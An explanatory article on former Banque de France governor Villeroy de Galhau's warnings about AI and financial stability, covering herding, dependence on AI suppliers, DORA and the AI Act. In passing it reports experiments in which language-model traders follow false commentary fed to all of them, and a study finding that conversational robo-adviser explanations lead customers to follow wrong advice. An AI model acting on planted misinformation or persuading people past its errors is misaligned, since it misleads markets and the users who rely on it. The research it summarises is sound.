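# François Villeroy de Galhau on AI risks to financial stability

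## Villeroy de Galhau's office and the Banque de France's work on AI

François Villeroy de Galhau is a French civil servant and banker who was governor of the Banque de France, the country's central bank, from 1 November 2015 to 1 June 2026. In his last year in office he warned in three speeches that artificial intelligence could make the financial system more fragile. In June 2025 he warned that investors might all follow similar tools, in October 2025 that finance depends on a few technology suppliers, and in May 2026 about faster cyberattacks. Each warning takes up a few sentences in a speech mostly about other things. His deputy and Banque de France staff set out the longer reasoning, and not all of it should be attributed to him.

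### Offices and powers

Villeroy de Galhau came to the central bank from BNP Paribas, where he had run domestic markets. As governor, he also chaired the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, and sat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. From January 2022 to 2 June 2026, he also chaired the board of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks own and use for banking, research and cooperation.

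Of these posts, the ACPR chair gave him the most direct authority over how French banks use AI, though that authority was not specific to AI. The ACPR supervises banks and insurers to limit the chance that they fail. Denis Beau, the Banque de France's first deputy governor, has also been the ACPR's designated chairman since 2017. In *The challenges posed by AI from the perspective of the central bank*, Beau (2026) told students in Brest that the rules for the financial sector apply to AI as they do to any other technology. An inspector could therefore question a bank about a faulty credit model, but as a matter of ordinary risk management.

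The ACPR did not yet have powers specific to AI when Villeroy de Galhau left office as governor. In *Fintechs et souveraineté*, Villeroy de Galhau (2025) welcomed the finance ministry's plan to put the ACPR in charge of the financial uses that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, classes as high-risk. According to Beau (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, the authority takes up that task in December 2027, eighteen months after the governor's departure. In the meantime, Villeroy de Galhau could prepare. In October 2025 the ACPR opened a directorate for innovation, data and technological risks, which brought together the staff who deal with new firms and those who supervise AI and cyber risk.

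His other seats gave him influence more than authority. The ECB directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, and its Governing Council can object to draft supervisory decisions, but he was one of more than twenty members. The board of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel oversees that institution and does not supervise commercial banks. In France he served on the High Council for Financial Stability, which limits most mortgages to 25 years and repayments to 35% of the borrower's income. The finance minister chairs that council, and Villeroy de Galhau described himself as merely its rapporteur.

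Villeroy de Galhau announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, calling it a "personal decision" (Agence Europe, *Christine Lagarde pays tribute to François Villeroy de Galhau's contribution*, 2026). Nine days later he told the National Assembly's finance committee that he was leaving to head Apprentis d'Auteuil, a foundation for children and young people in difficulty, and that nobody had asked him to go (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. François Villeroy de Galhau*, 2026). Emmanuel Moulin succeeded him as governor and within weeks addressed AI in *L'intelligence artificielle* (2026), describing it as an instrument whose effects depend on its uses, on people's ability to control it and on its governance.

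### Stability, systemic risk and procyclicality

Financial stability is the financial system's ability to keep lending, paying and insuring through shocks. In a stable system, a bakery's customers can still pay by card when share prices collapse, and its bank still honours the overdraft that covers the flour bill. Supervisors check for this with stress tests, which simulate a severe recession. The 2025 European test assumed a cumulative 6.4% fall in euro-area output. In that scenario, the main French banks' core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, would drop from 15.9% to 10.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Villeroy de Galhau (2026) reported in *Élargir l'horizon* that every one of them would still meet its requirements.

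Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads and impairs the whole financial system. For example, if savers read online that their bank is short of cash, they may withdraw their deposits the same afternoon. The bank then sells bonds quickly to pay them, which lowers the price of bonds that other banks own, and savers at those banks begin to worry too. Testing one bank at a time can miss this spread, so the ACPR, the Banque de France and the markets regulator have run a joint exercise across the financial system. Villeroy de Galhau said in May 2026, before the final results, that the exercise already confirmed how much the links between institutions matter.

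Procyclicality is the tendency of behaviour or rules to amplify market rises and falls. Mortgage lending is a familiar example, and it can amplify price swings even when no one acts foolishly. When house prices rise, the security behind each loan is worth more, so banks lend more freely, which pushes prices up further. When prices fall, banks lend more cautiously, buyers drop out and prices fall faster.

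### AI in French banks and insurers

The warnings matter because banks already use AI widely. In *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision*, a speech to a conference in Lisbon on 27 October 2025, Beau (2025) cited a recent ACPR survey and said that nearly all banks and insurers in France now operate AI systems. The firms said they aimed to improve efficiency, customer service and risk management. Beau cited a similar finding from an ACPR survey in Brest in April 2026. In September 2026 he dated the survey to 2025 and specified that the firms had AI uses in production, rather than only in trials.

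That is strong evidence that AI is widespread, but weak evidence of how much depends on it, because a bank with a single chatbot counts the same as one that automates its lending.

Brousse, Fliche and colleagues describe the uses of AI in more detail in a chapter of the June 2024 Financial Stability Report, the Banque de France's twice-yearly assessment of risks to the French financial system. Banks can use machine learning to produce a credit score from an applicant's financial data, which shortens the wait for a loan and can predict defaults better. Insurers use AI to tailor prices to customers and to assess claims from photographs. Both industries use it to look for fraud and money laundering. Traders use machine learning to decide how to execute orders, and asset managers use it to value assets and build portfolios.

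In 2024, Brousse and colleagues judged that the financial sector's use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was limited and mostly internal. By February 2026, it was the most widely used form of AI among the market firms that answered a survey by the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), the French markets regulator. AMF (2026) found that 90% of respondents used AI or planned to do so soon, and that more than half of the uses they listed were already in production, mainly at large firms. Use of generative AI appears to have grown, but the two documents cover different kinds of firm, so they do not show exactly how much.

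Most of the uses in the AMF survey were internal, such as office assistants and tools that extract information from documents or summarise them. These tools are unlikely to set off a wave of selling, but they can leave a firm dependent on the company that supplies the model. The survey therefore supports concerns about supplier dependence more than concerns about herding.

The Banque de France also uses AI. By 2024 it had about ten applications with AI features, including a credit-rating model that helps analysts assess companies and a tool that searches bank transactions for signs of money laundering. The ACPR later built Véridic, a language model that reads the information sheets of life insurance products and sorts them by complexity. Beau said in Brest that the bank was choosing an assistant able to handle sensitive data. He listed the dangers of that choice, which are much the same as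 those banks face when they buy AI: reliance on one supplier, exposure to foreign law, sudden price rises and the loss of an essential service.

### The 2024 chapter and Beau's speeches

Claire Brousse, Olivier Fliche, Jules Joyez and Julien Uri wrote the 2024 chapter, which appeared in an official Banque de France publication. The French text (Banque de France, 2024) dates from June 2024, a year before the governor's speech on herd behaviour. The chapter is good evidence of what the institution's staff thought, but it does not show that the governor held every view in it.

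The paper lists many more risks than Villeroy de Galhau does. Brousse and colleagues begin with herd behaviour, in which many market participants make the same trades at the same time, and the volatility and procyclicality it could cause. They add models that misjudge risk because their training data contain too few crises, reliance on a small number of suppliers, cyberattacks, and damage to a firm's reputation from biased or opaque results. They also include the risk that convincing false information could start a bank run.

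Two other items on the list concern the wider economy. If AI moves jobs between industries faster than people expect, companies and households in the industries that lose jobs may fail to repay their loans. Enthusiasm for AI has also driven up the share prices of the companies that sell it. Beau returned to both points in September 2026, citing possible business failures in some sectors and the debate over an AI "bubble".

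The chapter acknowledges that the potential effects of these dangers "remain difficult to quantify" because they depend on how widely and in what ways firms adopt AI. It argues mostly from mechanisms and examples, supported by surveys and other institutions' studies. It makes a reasonable case for watching these risks but offers no way to rank AI against other risks, such as a fall in property prices.

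Beau's speeches deal more with supervision. He had spoken on AI in finance at least as early as December 2024, in Beau (2024), in *Mastering AI in the financial sector*, six months before the governor's June 2025 warning. In Lisbon he named three groups that AI puts at risk. The financial system depends on a few model providers that are also its main cloud providers, individual firms can lose money through badly managed systems, and consumers can suffer directly. Most of the speech then concerns what a supervisor should do:

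- ask firms only for what the AI Act adds to existing rules, such as checks for discrimination and for opacity, the difficulty of knowing how a model reached its result;
- concentrate on the systems that pose significant risks, and inspect the algorithms themselves where necessary;
- develop a method for assessing performance, robustness, fairness, explainability and cybersecurity, partly in workshops with the firms.

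The Brest speech of 2 April 2026 covers more topics, including growth, inflation and the central bank's own software. Beau said in it that AI was "already having an impact on our financial stability mandate" because financial firms use it so widely. He saw no reason yet for the ECB to change the way it sets interest rates.

In both cities, Beau, the governor's deputy, named dependence on suppliers but did not mention herd behaviour. He therefore supported the governor's warning about suppliers twice, while the closest match for the governor's warning about herd behaviour is the 2024 chapter.

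### The governor's own statements

AI was one topic among many for Villeroy de Galhau. *Where there is danger, a rescuing element grows as well* (Villeroy de Galhau, 2025) set out three threats to finance: unpredictable politics, new technology, and the growth of lending and investment outside the banks. Under new technology he discussed both AI and crypto-assets, and he began by crediting AI with productivity gains of between 0.3% and 1% a year. In October 2025 he discussed AI and quantum computing in the same passage.

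At the February 2026 hearing, Philippe Juvin, a deputy and the finance committee's general rapporteur, asked about a crisis in private debt, a crypto bubble, and investors' possible doubts about the returns on their enormous spending on AI. The governor replied that the risks were real and could add up, and that all three were much larger in the United States. He added that Europe was less exposed partly because it had developed less AI, which he regretted.

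Villeroy de Galhau's annual letter to the President of the Republic, dated 4 May 2026, is included here because it does not mention AI risk. The table below lists the letter (Villeroy de Galhau, 2026, *Lettre au Président de la République 2026*) alongside his other statements from June 2025 onward.

| Date | Source | What he said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Villeroy de Galhau, Paris Finance Forum | A concentrated AI market could increase dependence on outside firms; similar tools could amplify herd behaviour, volatility and procyclicality |
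| 9 October 2025 | Villeroy de Galhau, ACPR-AMF Fintech Forum | Concentration in specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models could worsen dependence on outside firms |
| 18 February 2026 | Assemblée nationale, finance committee hearing | Doubts about returns on AI investment are a real risk, which can combine with others and is larger in the United States |
| 4 May 2026 | Villeroy de Galhau, letter to the President | AI may be an opportunity for productivity, but makes research and training more decisive |
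| 21 May 2026 | Villeroy de Galhau, ACPR annual report | A "quantum leap" in some generative models demands faster responses to cyber threats |

The governor also discusses financial stability in the letter. He lists high share prices, public debt, private credit and crypto-assets as the markets' weak spots, and worries that the war in the Middle East could set off turbulence in some of them. High share prices may partly reflect hopes for AI, as Brousse and colleagues had noted in 2024, but he does not make the connection. The omission suggests that in early May he ranked other dangers higher, but it is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about AI, because the letter is mainly about the oil shock and fifteen years of French economic performance. Seventeen days later, presenting the ACPR's annual report for the last time, he called cyber risk a true systemic risk and named Mythos, Anthropic's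 AI model, as one reason not to take past progress for granted.

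## The June 2025 speech on herd behaviour in markets

Villeroy de Galhau gave the earliest of the three warnings at the Paris Finance Forum on 10 June 2025. He called AI "a decisive boost for productivity", then added that it might also amplify financial vulnerabilities. He gave two examples. One was dependence on outside suppliers, which he discussed again that October. The other, which he covered in one sentence, was that the use of "the same types of tools" could amplify herd behaviour, "resulting in greater volatility and procyclicality".

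Villeroy de Galhau said that AI "could" make investors move together, but did not claim that it already had. He offered no measurement, past episode or estimate of the odds to support this hypothesis, and none of the speech's 21 endnotes is attached to the passage on AI. His proposals in the second half covered crypto-assets, non-bank finance and European capital markets, but not AI. The reasoning behind the hypothesis is in the Banque de France's 2024 chapter.

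### How similar tools could deepen a fall in prices

Brousse and colleagues describe a chain of events that begins with ordinary purchases of software:

1. Many investors use similar AI tools, which give them similar recommendations.
2. The tools recommend selling an asset. Several large investors sell at once, and the price falls.
3. Other investors' tools treat the fall as a reason to sell, so the price falls further. This also affects hedges, the positions that investors hold to offset losses.
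4. Weaker investors face sudden demands for cash.
5. To raise it they sell other assets, and prices fall in markets that had nothing to do with the first sale.

The chapter adds that the early steps can happen fast enough to cause a "flash crash", a collapse in prices within minutes.

An invented example shows why it matters whether funds use similar models. Ten funds own the same share, and each €100 million of net sales lowers its price by 0.5%. If all ten use one model, and bad news triggers a signal for each to sell €100 million, net sales come to €1 billion and the price falls 5%. That fall triggers another sell signal, and a second round of selling begins. If the funds use varied models, the same news might lead four to sell €100 million each, three to buy €100 million each and three to do nothing. Net sales are then only €100 million and the price falls 0.5%, which may be too little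 to set off a second round.

The example leaves out other investors, who may stop the slide by buying if the price falls too far. It also leaves out whether the ten funds were right. If the news did make the company worth 5% less, they moved the price to the correct level, and the varied funds were too slow.

The last two steps in the chain would follow any sharp fall in prices, whether or not AI caused it. They depend on how many investors have borrowed money or promised their clients quick withdrawals. Villeroy de Galhau discussed that problem in the same speech, under the heading of non-bank finance. He said hedge funds accounted for more than half of secondary trading in European government debt and could amplify volatility when markets were tense. He did not connect this with AI, but AI-driven selling would do more damage in a market full of indebted funds.

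Brousse and colleagues also explain why investors' AI tools might become less varied. AI models increasingly learn from text that other AI models wrote. If a few suppliers produce most of that text, the models trained on it could become more alike, and two funds with different software could receive much the same advice. Brousse and colleagues give no data on how similar investors' tools are. For the herding argument, they cite an earlier ACPR paper by Su Yang and Olivier Fliche, a co-author of the chapter.

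### Opacity and the robo-adviser study

Herding is harder to stop if investors do not know what their tools will do. Brousse and colleagues argue that users who do not fully understand a model may struggle to predict its behaviour in different market conditions, or to change strategy when it performs badly. In the example above, a manager who did not know that the model sells after any 5% fall would find out only during the fall, and so could not set a limit in advance.

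The chapter gives two reasons for this opacity. Neural networks are hard to interpret because they rely on non-linear relationships, so the effect of one input can depend on many others. Some AI companies also keep the workings of their tools secret to protect their intellectual property, so a bank that builds such a tool into its services may see neither the model's parameters nor its sources. A contract or a law could require a supplier to disclose more, but disclosure alone would not make a neural network easy to understand.

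Having the tool explain its advice may not be enough. Brousse and colleagues describe an ACPR study of robo-advisers, online services that recommend investments automatically. Explanations in conversational form tended to inflate customers' confidence and made them more likely to follow incorrect recommendations. The chapter does not give the size of the effect, and customers may be easier to persuade than professional traders. Still, the finding suggests that a supervisor should check whether an explanation helps people catch errors, not merely whether the tool provides one.

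The argument about opaque AI comes from the staff-written chapter and, more briefly, from Beau, who raised it in Lisbon as a matter for supervisors to check. Villeroy de Galhau did not make it in his June 2025 speech. He complained there of opacity in non-bank finance, where he said even banks sometimes struggle to assess their exposure to private funds.

### The Federal Reserve experiment

Three months after the speech, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee published *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), which tested whether AI agents herd. It repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

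The participants trade one asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. They also see the current price and the earlier trades. In every round, each participant says what they would do on a white signal and on a blue one. A computer then picks one participant to trade, and the price adjusts. A participant who buys on white and sells on blue is using their own information, while one who makes the same trade on either signal is ignoring it. Hansen and Lee count ignoring the signal as herding if the trade is also the one most others have made.

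The experiment had two main versions. In the first, everyone knows that news has arrived, the price fully reflects earlier trades, and following one's own signal is always best. The AI agents followed their signal in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The agents ignored their signal and traded anyway in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals. In all of these cases, the agents traded against the crowd.

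In the second version, herding can pay. The market maker, who sets the price, thinks there is only a 15% chance that any news exists, and so moves the price slowly. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and that earlier buyers probably had signals too. After several purchases the price may still be too low, and even a trader with a bad signal should buy. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, their slides for a June 2026 conference, gave a detailed breakdown for this version:

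| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the crowd | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Traded against the crowd | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Other, mostly not trading on one or both signals | 40.5% | 2.6% | 27.3% |

The middle columns are weaker evidence of a benefit to financial stability than they appear to be, because the professionals herded in only 6% of decisions, which left little herding for the AI agents to reduce. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from professionals who held back from trading.

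The agents also avoided herding partly because of mistakes. In one round, the earlier trades were four purchases and one sale, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, and chose to sell. It ignored the earlier trades, which raised the expected value to 83 even with a bad signal. Such errors reduced the agents' earnings, which averaged 3.8 units of the game's currency, against 15 for agents that Hansen and Lee told when herding would be profitable.

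Those better-informed agents herded in almost half of their decisions. Hansen and Lee expect banks and funds that adapt a model for trading to tune it to make money. The low rate of herding in off-the-shelf models is therefore weak evidence about the tools that investors will use. All four models also date from 2024 or early 2025.

In another variation, Hansen and Lee reversed the usual convention by making red the good signal and green the bad one. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. If ten funds had all used Claude 3.5, they would have made the same mistake at the same time.

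That is close to what worried Villeroy de Galhau, but the experiment was not designed to test it. Hansen and Lee define herding as imitation, in which a trader sets aside private information to follow others. The governor's version doesn't require imitation, because the same tool gives everyone the same answer. Hansen and Lee write that this concern is relevant and leave it to future research. Their results do bear on the third step of the chapter's chain, in which falling prices prompt more selling. Some of their agents instead bought after a steep fall, though they had a simple way to work out what the asset was worth, which real investors lack.

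### Tests of similar tools

A later study comes closer to the governor's claim. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 situations. They first removed the part of each answer that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, since any sensible trader should respond to it. They then measured how closely what was left of the answers matched.

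If the remainders are unrelated, they cancel out in a large market. If they move together, some of the effect stays however many traders there are. Ross and colleagues express this as a formula for the variance of the average remainder:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between traders. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. If ρ is one half, averaging over ten traders leaves 55% of a single trader's variance, and averaging over a thousand leaves just over 50%. For the seven models, the part that would never cancel was 0.010, about half of the single-model variance of 0.021.

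More capable models also behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Having funds buy from different suppliers may therefore not prevent herding, since the ten funds in the worked example could use ten brands and still sell together. But the evidence is thin, because seven models make only 21 pairs, and the pairs are not independent, since each model appears in six of them. A sample this small could easily miss a real effect of sharing a supplier.

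Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. All the AI traders in each market used the same model, which is the situation Villeroy de Galhau described. As the AI traders' share grew, the price followed the asset's true value more closely, because they had accurate information and their shared model led them to agree on what to do with it.

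The result reversed when the researchers gave every trader the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. In markets made up only of AI traders, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

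Both halves of that experiment are extreme. Real investors never receive a reliable figure for an asset's true value, and they rarely all read the same false message a hundred times in a row. But the contrast makes the governor's warning more precise. Similar tools can steady a market when they are right, but they are dangerous when they share an error, whether it comes from their training or from false news, including the deepfakes that the 2024 chapter warns about.

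Other experiments suggest that AI tools are less alike than this. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of laboratory markets with six traders and fifty periods, different language models behaved very differently. The study also cautions that earlier, calmer results may reflect too little variety among the traders, and that adding a new kind of trader need not reduce volatility. So variety does not guarantee stability either, and the worked example, in which purchases and sales cancel out neatly, may be too optimistic.

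The type of AI also matters. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared language models with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Villeroy de Galhau spoke only of "tools", which covers both. A supervisor would want to know which kind a fund uses before judging the risk it poses.

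None of this settles the claim about procyclicality, which concerns markets already under strain. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents follow the crowd more when markets are stressed. Evidence from real markets would help more than another simulation, but to get it, supervisors would need to know which models funds use for trading and whether funds with the same model buy and sell together.

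European institutions have reached a similarly cautious position. In November 2026, the ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that common technology could expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. That supports the first step of the chain, in which firms come to rely on the same systems, but does not show that they then make the same trades. Weistroffer also called for better data on the use of AI and changes to market safeguards.

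The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks across the whole financial system, published a report by its scientific committee in December 2025. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a later SUERF note on the report, focuses on how AI's properties interact with existing sources of systemic risk. This approach suits the herding argument, since forced sales and borrowed money were dangerous long before AI. The note also describes AI's medium- and long-term effect on the economy as uncertain.

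### The separate risk of a fall in AI valuations

AI could also cause investors losses even if nobody used it to trade. If AI companies earn less than investors expect, their share prices will fall, causing losses for shareholders and lenders. The June 2025 warning concerned a different risk, which comes from how investors make decisions.

Philippe Juvin raised this AI risk at the hearing of 18 February 2026, and Villeroy de Galhau answered him on it together with private debt and crypto-assets. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he replied that the three risks could add up and were larger in the United States. He would not predict where a crisis might begin, but said that crises generally start in the United States and that attempts at deregulation there were not reassuring. He also said that a major crisis would weaken activity and push inflation down, one of his reasons for thinking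 euro-area inflation was more likely to undershoot than overshoot.

As a remedy, he wanted Europe to keep to international rules, beginning with Basel III, the global standards for bank capital, while simplifying some regulations. He proposed nothing specific to AI and gave no view on whether AI shares were overpriced. He spent much more of the answer on crypto-assets, where he said plainly that there had been a bubble.

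By November 2026 the ECB was more explicit. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes AI valuations as dependent on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and notes that AI companies are taking on more debt. It also points to circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers invest in one another and buy one another's products. These deals make it hard to tell how much demand comes from other customers.

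The review partly supports Villeroy de Galhau's claim that Europe is less exposed. Its foreword suggests that a correction in AI-related assets might not directly hit euro-area banks hard. But losses could reach the banks through their strong links with investment funds and other non-banks, some of which are more vulnerable. Disappointing news about AI could also prompt many trading tools to sell at once. The funds' holdings would then lose value just as their software generated sell signals.

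## The October 2025 speech on dependence on AI and cloud suppliers

Villeroy de Galhau returned to outside suppliers on 9 October 2025, in a speech at the ACPR and AMF's Fintech Forum. The theme was sovereignty, roughly Europe's ability to run its own finance, money and technology. Most of the speech dealt with investment and digital currencies, but near the end he said that concentration in the AI market, whether in specialised hardware, cloud services or pre-trained foundation models, could worsen the risk of dependence on third parties.

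This was more specific than his June warning, but he gave no figures and did not explain how concentration would harm a bank.

### Chips, clouds and models

The hardware is mainly the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Banks usually rent time on these chips from a cloud company, so in a shortage they may face higher prices or be unable to get enough capacity. Switching to another chip maker is slow because few companies design such chips, developers often write software for one maker's chips, and factories cannot fill a large new order in weeks.

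Cloud services are standardised computing services that a firm uses remotely. A bank that changes supplier has to copy its data, rebuild any applications that rely on the old supplier's databases and security tools, and test everything while customers keep making payments. If many banks left the same supplier in the same week, its rivals might not have enough capacity to serve them.

A bank that replaces its foundation model, a large pre-trained AI model that other firms adapt to their own uses, must repeat its tests before it trusts the new one with loan files. The bank has tuned its instructions and checks to the old model, and the new one will give different answers. The switch looks easier because a programmer can often send the same question to a different model within an afternoon.

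Financial firms in Britain have reached a similar view. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites minutes of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which found that concentration comes from the nature of AI supply, particularly in models and computing power, where alternatives can be scarce. Brousse and colleagues had given one reason in the 2024 chapter: models cost so much to develop that a few large suppliers may dominate.

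Banks may be less dependent than this implies. In his 2026 speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said that banks mostly develop their proprietary AI tools in-house and use specialised suppliers for cybersecurity and regulatory reporting, according to Digital Watch's summary, *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems*. Developing tools in-house helps if a vendor goes bankrupt, but much less if those tools run on a rented cloud or adapt another company's model.

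### How one failure reaches many banks

Brousse and colleagues compare the danger to the risk that arises when many firms use the same software. If firms all rely on a few AI tools, a failure or outage at one supplier can interrupt all their operations. A single dominant supplier could also tighten the links between financial firms and help a shock spread.

Suppose thirty banks use one company's model to screen payments for fraud, and the company releases an update that wrongly flags thousands of genuine payments. Each bank must let payments through unchecked, hold them for staff to review, or stop them. If the banks hold them, wages and payments to suppliers arrive late, even at banks that never bought the model. Some of the people and businesses waiting for that money then miss payments of their own.

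A complete outage would be obvious, but a bank could take days to notice a faulty update that left the tool running and giving wrong answers. The harm also depends on the task and how long the failure lasts, since thirty banks can manage a day without a chatbot but not a week without payments.

Brousse and colleagues add that AI could make finance itself more concentrated, because large banks can better afford to develop their own tools. This complicates the case against shared suppliers, since a small bank that could not rent a model would fall further behind. Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) describes the Czech Republic as a small market where many institutions will rely on shared platforms, clouds and foundation models. It recommends choosing suppliers carefully and having exit plans, rather than avoiding shared suppliers.

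### Evidence of concentration

The chapter gave OpenAI 39% of the generative AI market, Microsoft 30%, Amazon 8% and Google 7%. These figures are now out of date. They also covered customers of every kind, so they did not measure how much banks relied on each company. Even at the time, they probably understated the concentration, because Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models through its own cloud.

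Newer evidence covers technology suppliers in general. DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, has required firms to report major incidents since January 2025. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). Finance Magnates' *AMF Puts AI-Driven Cyber Risk at the Centre* gives a total of 3,383 incidents, of which around a third affected more than one country and about 10% were cybersecurity incidents.

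These figures support Villeroy de Galhau's concern about suppliers and suggest that ordinary breakdowns are far more common than attacks. They are weaker evidence about AI, because they count a failed payment server the same way as a failed AI model. They also count incidents rather than suppliers, so one cloud outage reported by forty banks adds forty to the total.

In November 2026, Weistroffer also identified concentration among AI model and cloud suppliers as a risk and called for stronger oversight of the critical ones, according to EconoTimes. In the study, Weistroffer adds that banks are exposed through the companies they lend to, whose businesses AI is changing. A bank with its own computers could therefore still lose money when AI disrupts its borrowers. Supervisors most need to know how many banks would lose an essential service if one model became unavailable, but neither the incident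 report nor the old market shares show this.

### DORA's rules on suppliers

At the forum, Villeroy de Galhau reminded firms that supervision of critical technology suppliers does not relieve them of responsibility for their own risks. Firms must keep control of their whole subcontracting chain and audit their suppliers regularly.

The chain of suppliers can be long. A fintech might buy a chatbot from a small software company that uses an AI laboratory's model, which runs on another company's cloud. The fintech has a contract only with the software company, but it must find out who the other suppliers are and what happens if one of them fails. It may have little power to make a large AI laboratory answer its questions.

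He suggested that firms share audits of their suppliers, as German banks do. One team could inspect a cloud company on behalf of twenty banks, which would cut the cost and give the banks more leverage when requesting documents. But any fault the team missed would go undetected by all twenty banks, and sharing audits would not make the market less concentrated.

On 18 November 2025, six weeks after the speech, the three European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and markets published their first list of critical suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began with registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. They also considered how hard each supplier would be to replace, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT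 third‑party providers*.

The list had 19 names. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms. PayTechLaw adds Oracle and two German companies, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The list therefore covers the cloud part of Villeroy de Galhau's warning well. Neither account mentions a company that mainly develops foundation models, although Google and Microsoft sell models as well as computing power. Chip makers are even further outside DORA's scope, because most sell equipment to cloud companies rather than technology services to banks.

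Each critical supplier has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier ignores its recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend the service. That threat is hard to carry out because banks could not quickly replace a critical supplier.

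Distance also makes oversight difficult. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in January, in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, that some suppliers' EU subsidiaries were on the list but that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited. For example, an overseer can question a subsidiary in Dublin while engineers in Seattle decide when to release an update.

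Britain has a similar regime. In November 2026 the Treasury named five more critical suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing its total to nine, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Suppliers other than cloud companies can also become common points of failure. Brousse and colleagues had mentioned BlackRock two years earlier, because many investors manage risk with its Aladdin system.

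### The AI Act and the ACPR

Villeroy de Galhau also discussed the AI Act. He promised that the ACPR, in its planned role overseeing high-risk AI in finance, would add as little as possible to firms' regulatory burden. It would focus on the greater risks and use its existing inspections where it could. He said financial regulation already contained much of what the Act requires.

Beau (2025) identified two main high-risk uses in finance: judging whether an individual can repay a loan, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. Financial regulation deals with institutions and how they are run, while the AI Act treats an AI system as a product that must be safe. A bank could therefore have sound risk management and still need to show that its scoring model treats applicants fairly.

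Under the government's plan, the ACPR would supervise only some of a bank's AI systems. DGCCRF and DGE's *Autorités françaises pour l'AI Act* (2025) assigned employment uses to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. A bank that used AI to approve loans and to sort job applications would therefore answer to the ACPR for the loans and the CNIL for the applications.

Parliament had not approved the ACPR's role when Villeroy de Galhau spoke, or when he left office. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, the government initially put the designations in a November 2025 bill adapting French law to EU law. In *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), the ACPR still presented its role to firms on 1 July 2026 as an assumption that Parliament had to confirm.

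The EU also postponed its high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring, which were due to apply in August 2026. The amendment delaying them came into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. Rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028.

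EU lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and national arrangements, which had made compliance "heavier than expected" (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

The delay matters more for borrowers than for supplier concentration. The ACPR's new task is to check whether individual credit and insurance systems meet the rules, not to limit how many banks buy from the same company. If forty banks relied on one supplier, a single outage could leave them all without their scoring models, even if each model was fair and well documented.

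### European suppliers and sovereignty

In October 2025, Villeroy de Galhau's remedies for technology were regulation, audits and greater technical skill at central banks. He did not ask banks to buy from European suppliers. In May 2026 he went further and called for "truly European clouds and AI" to increase financial and technological sovereignty, but named no supplier, budget or date (Villeroy de Galhau, 2026, *Broadening the horizon*). The call came in a passage about geopolitical rivalry, where he also said that Europe could not ignore its interdependence with others.

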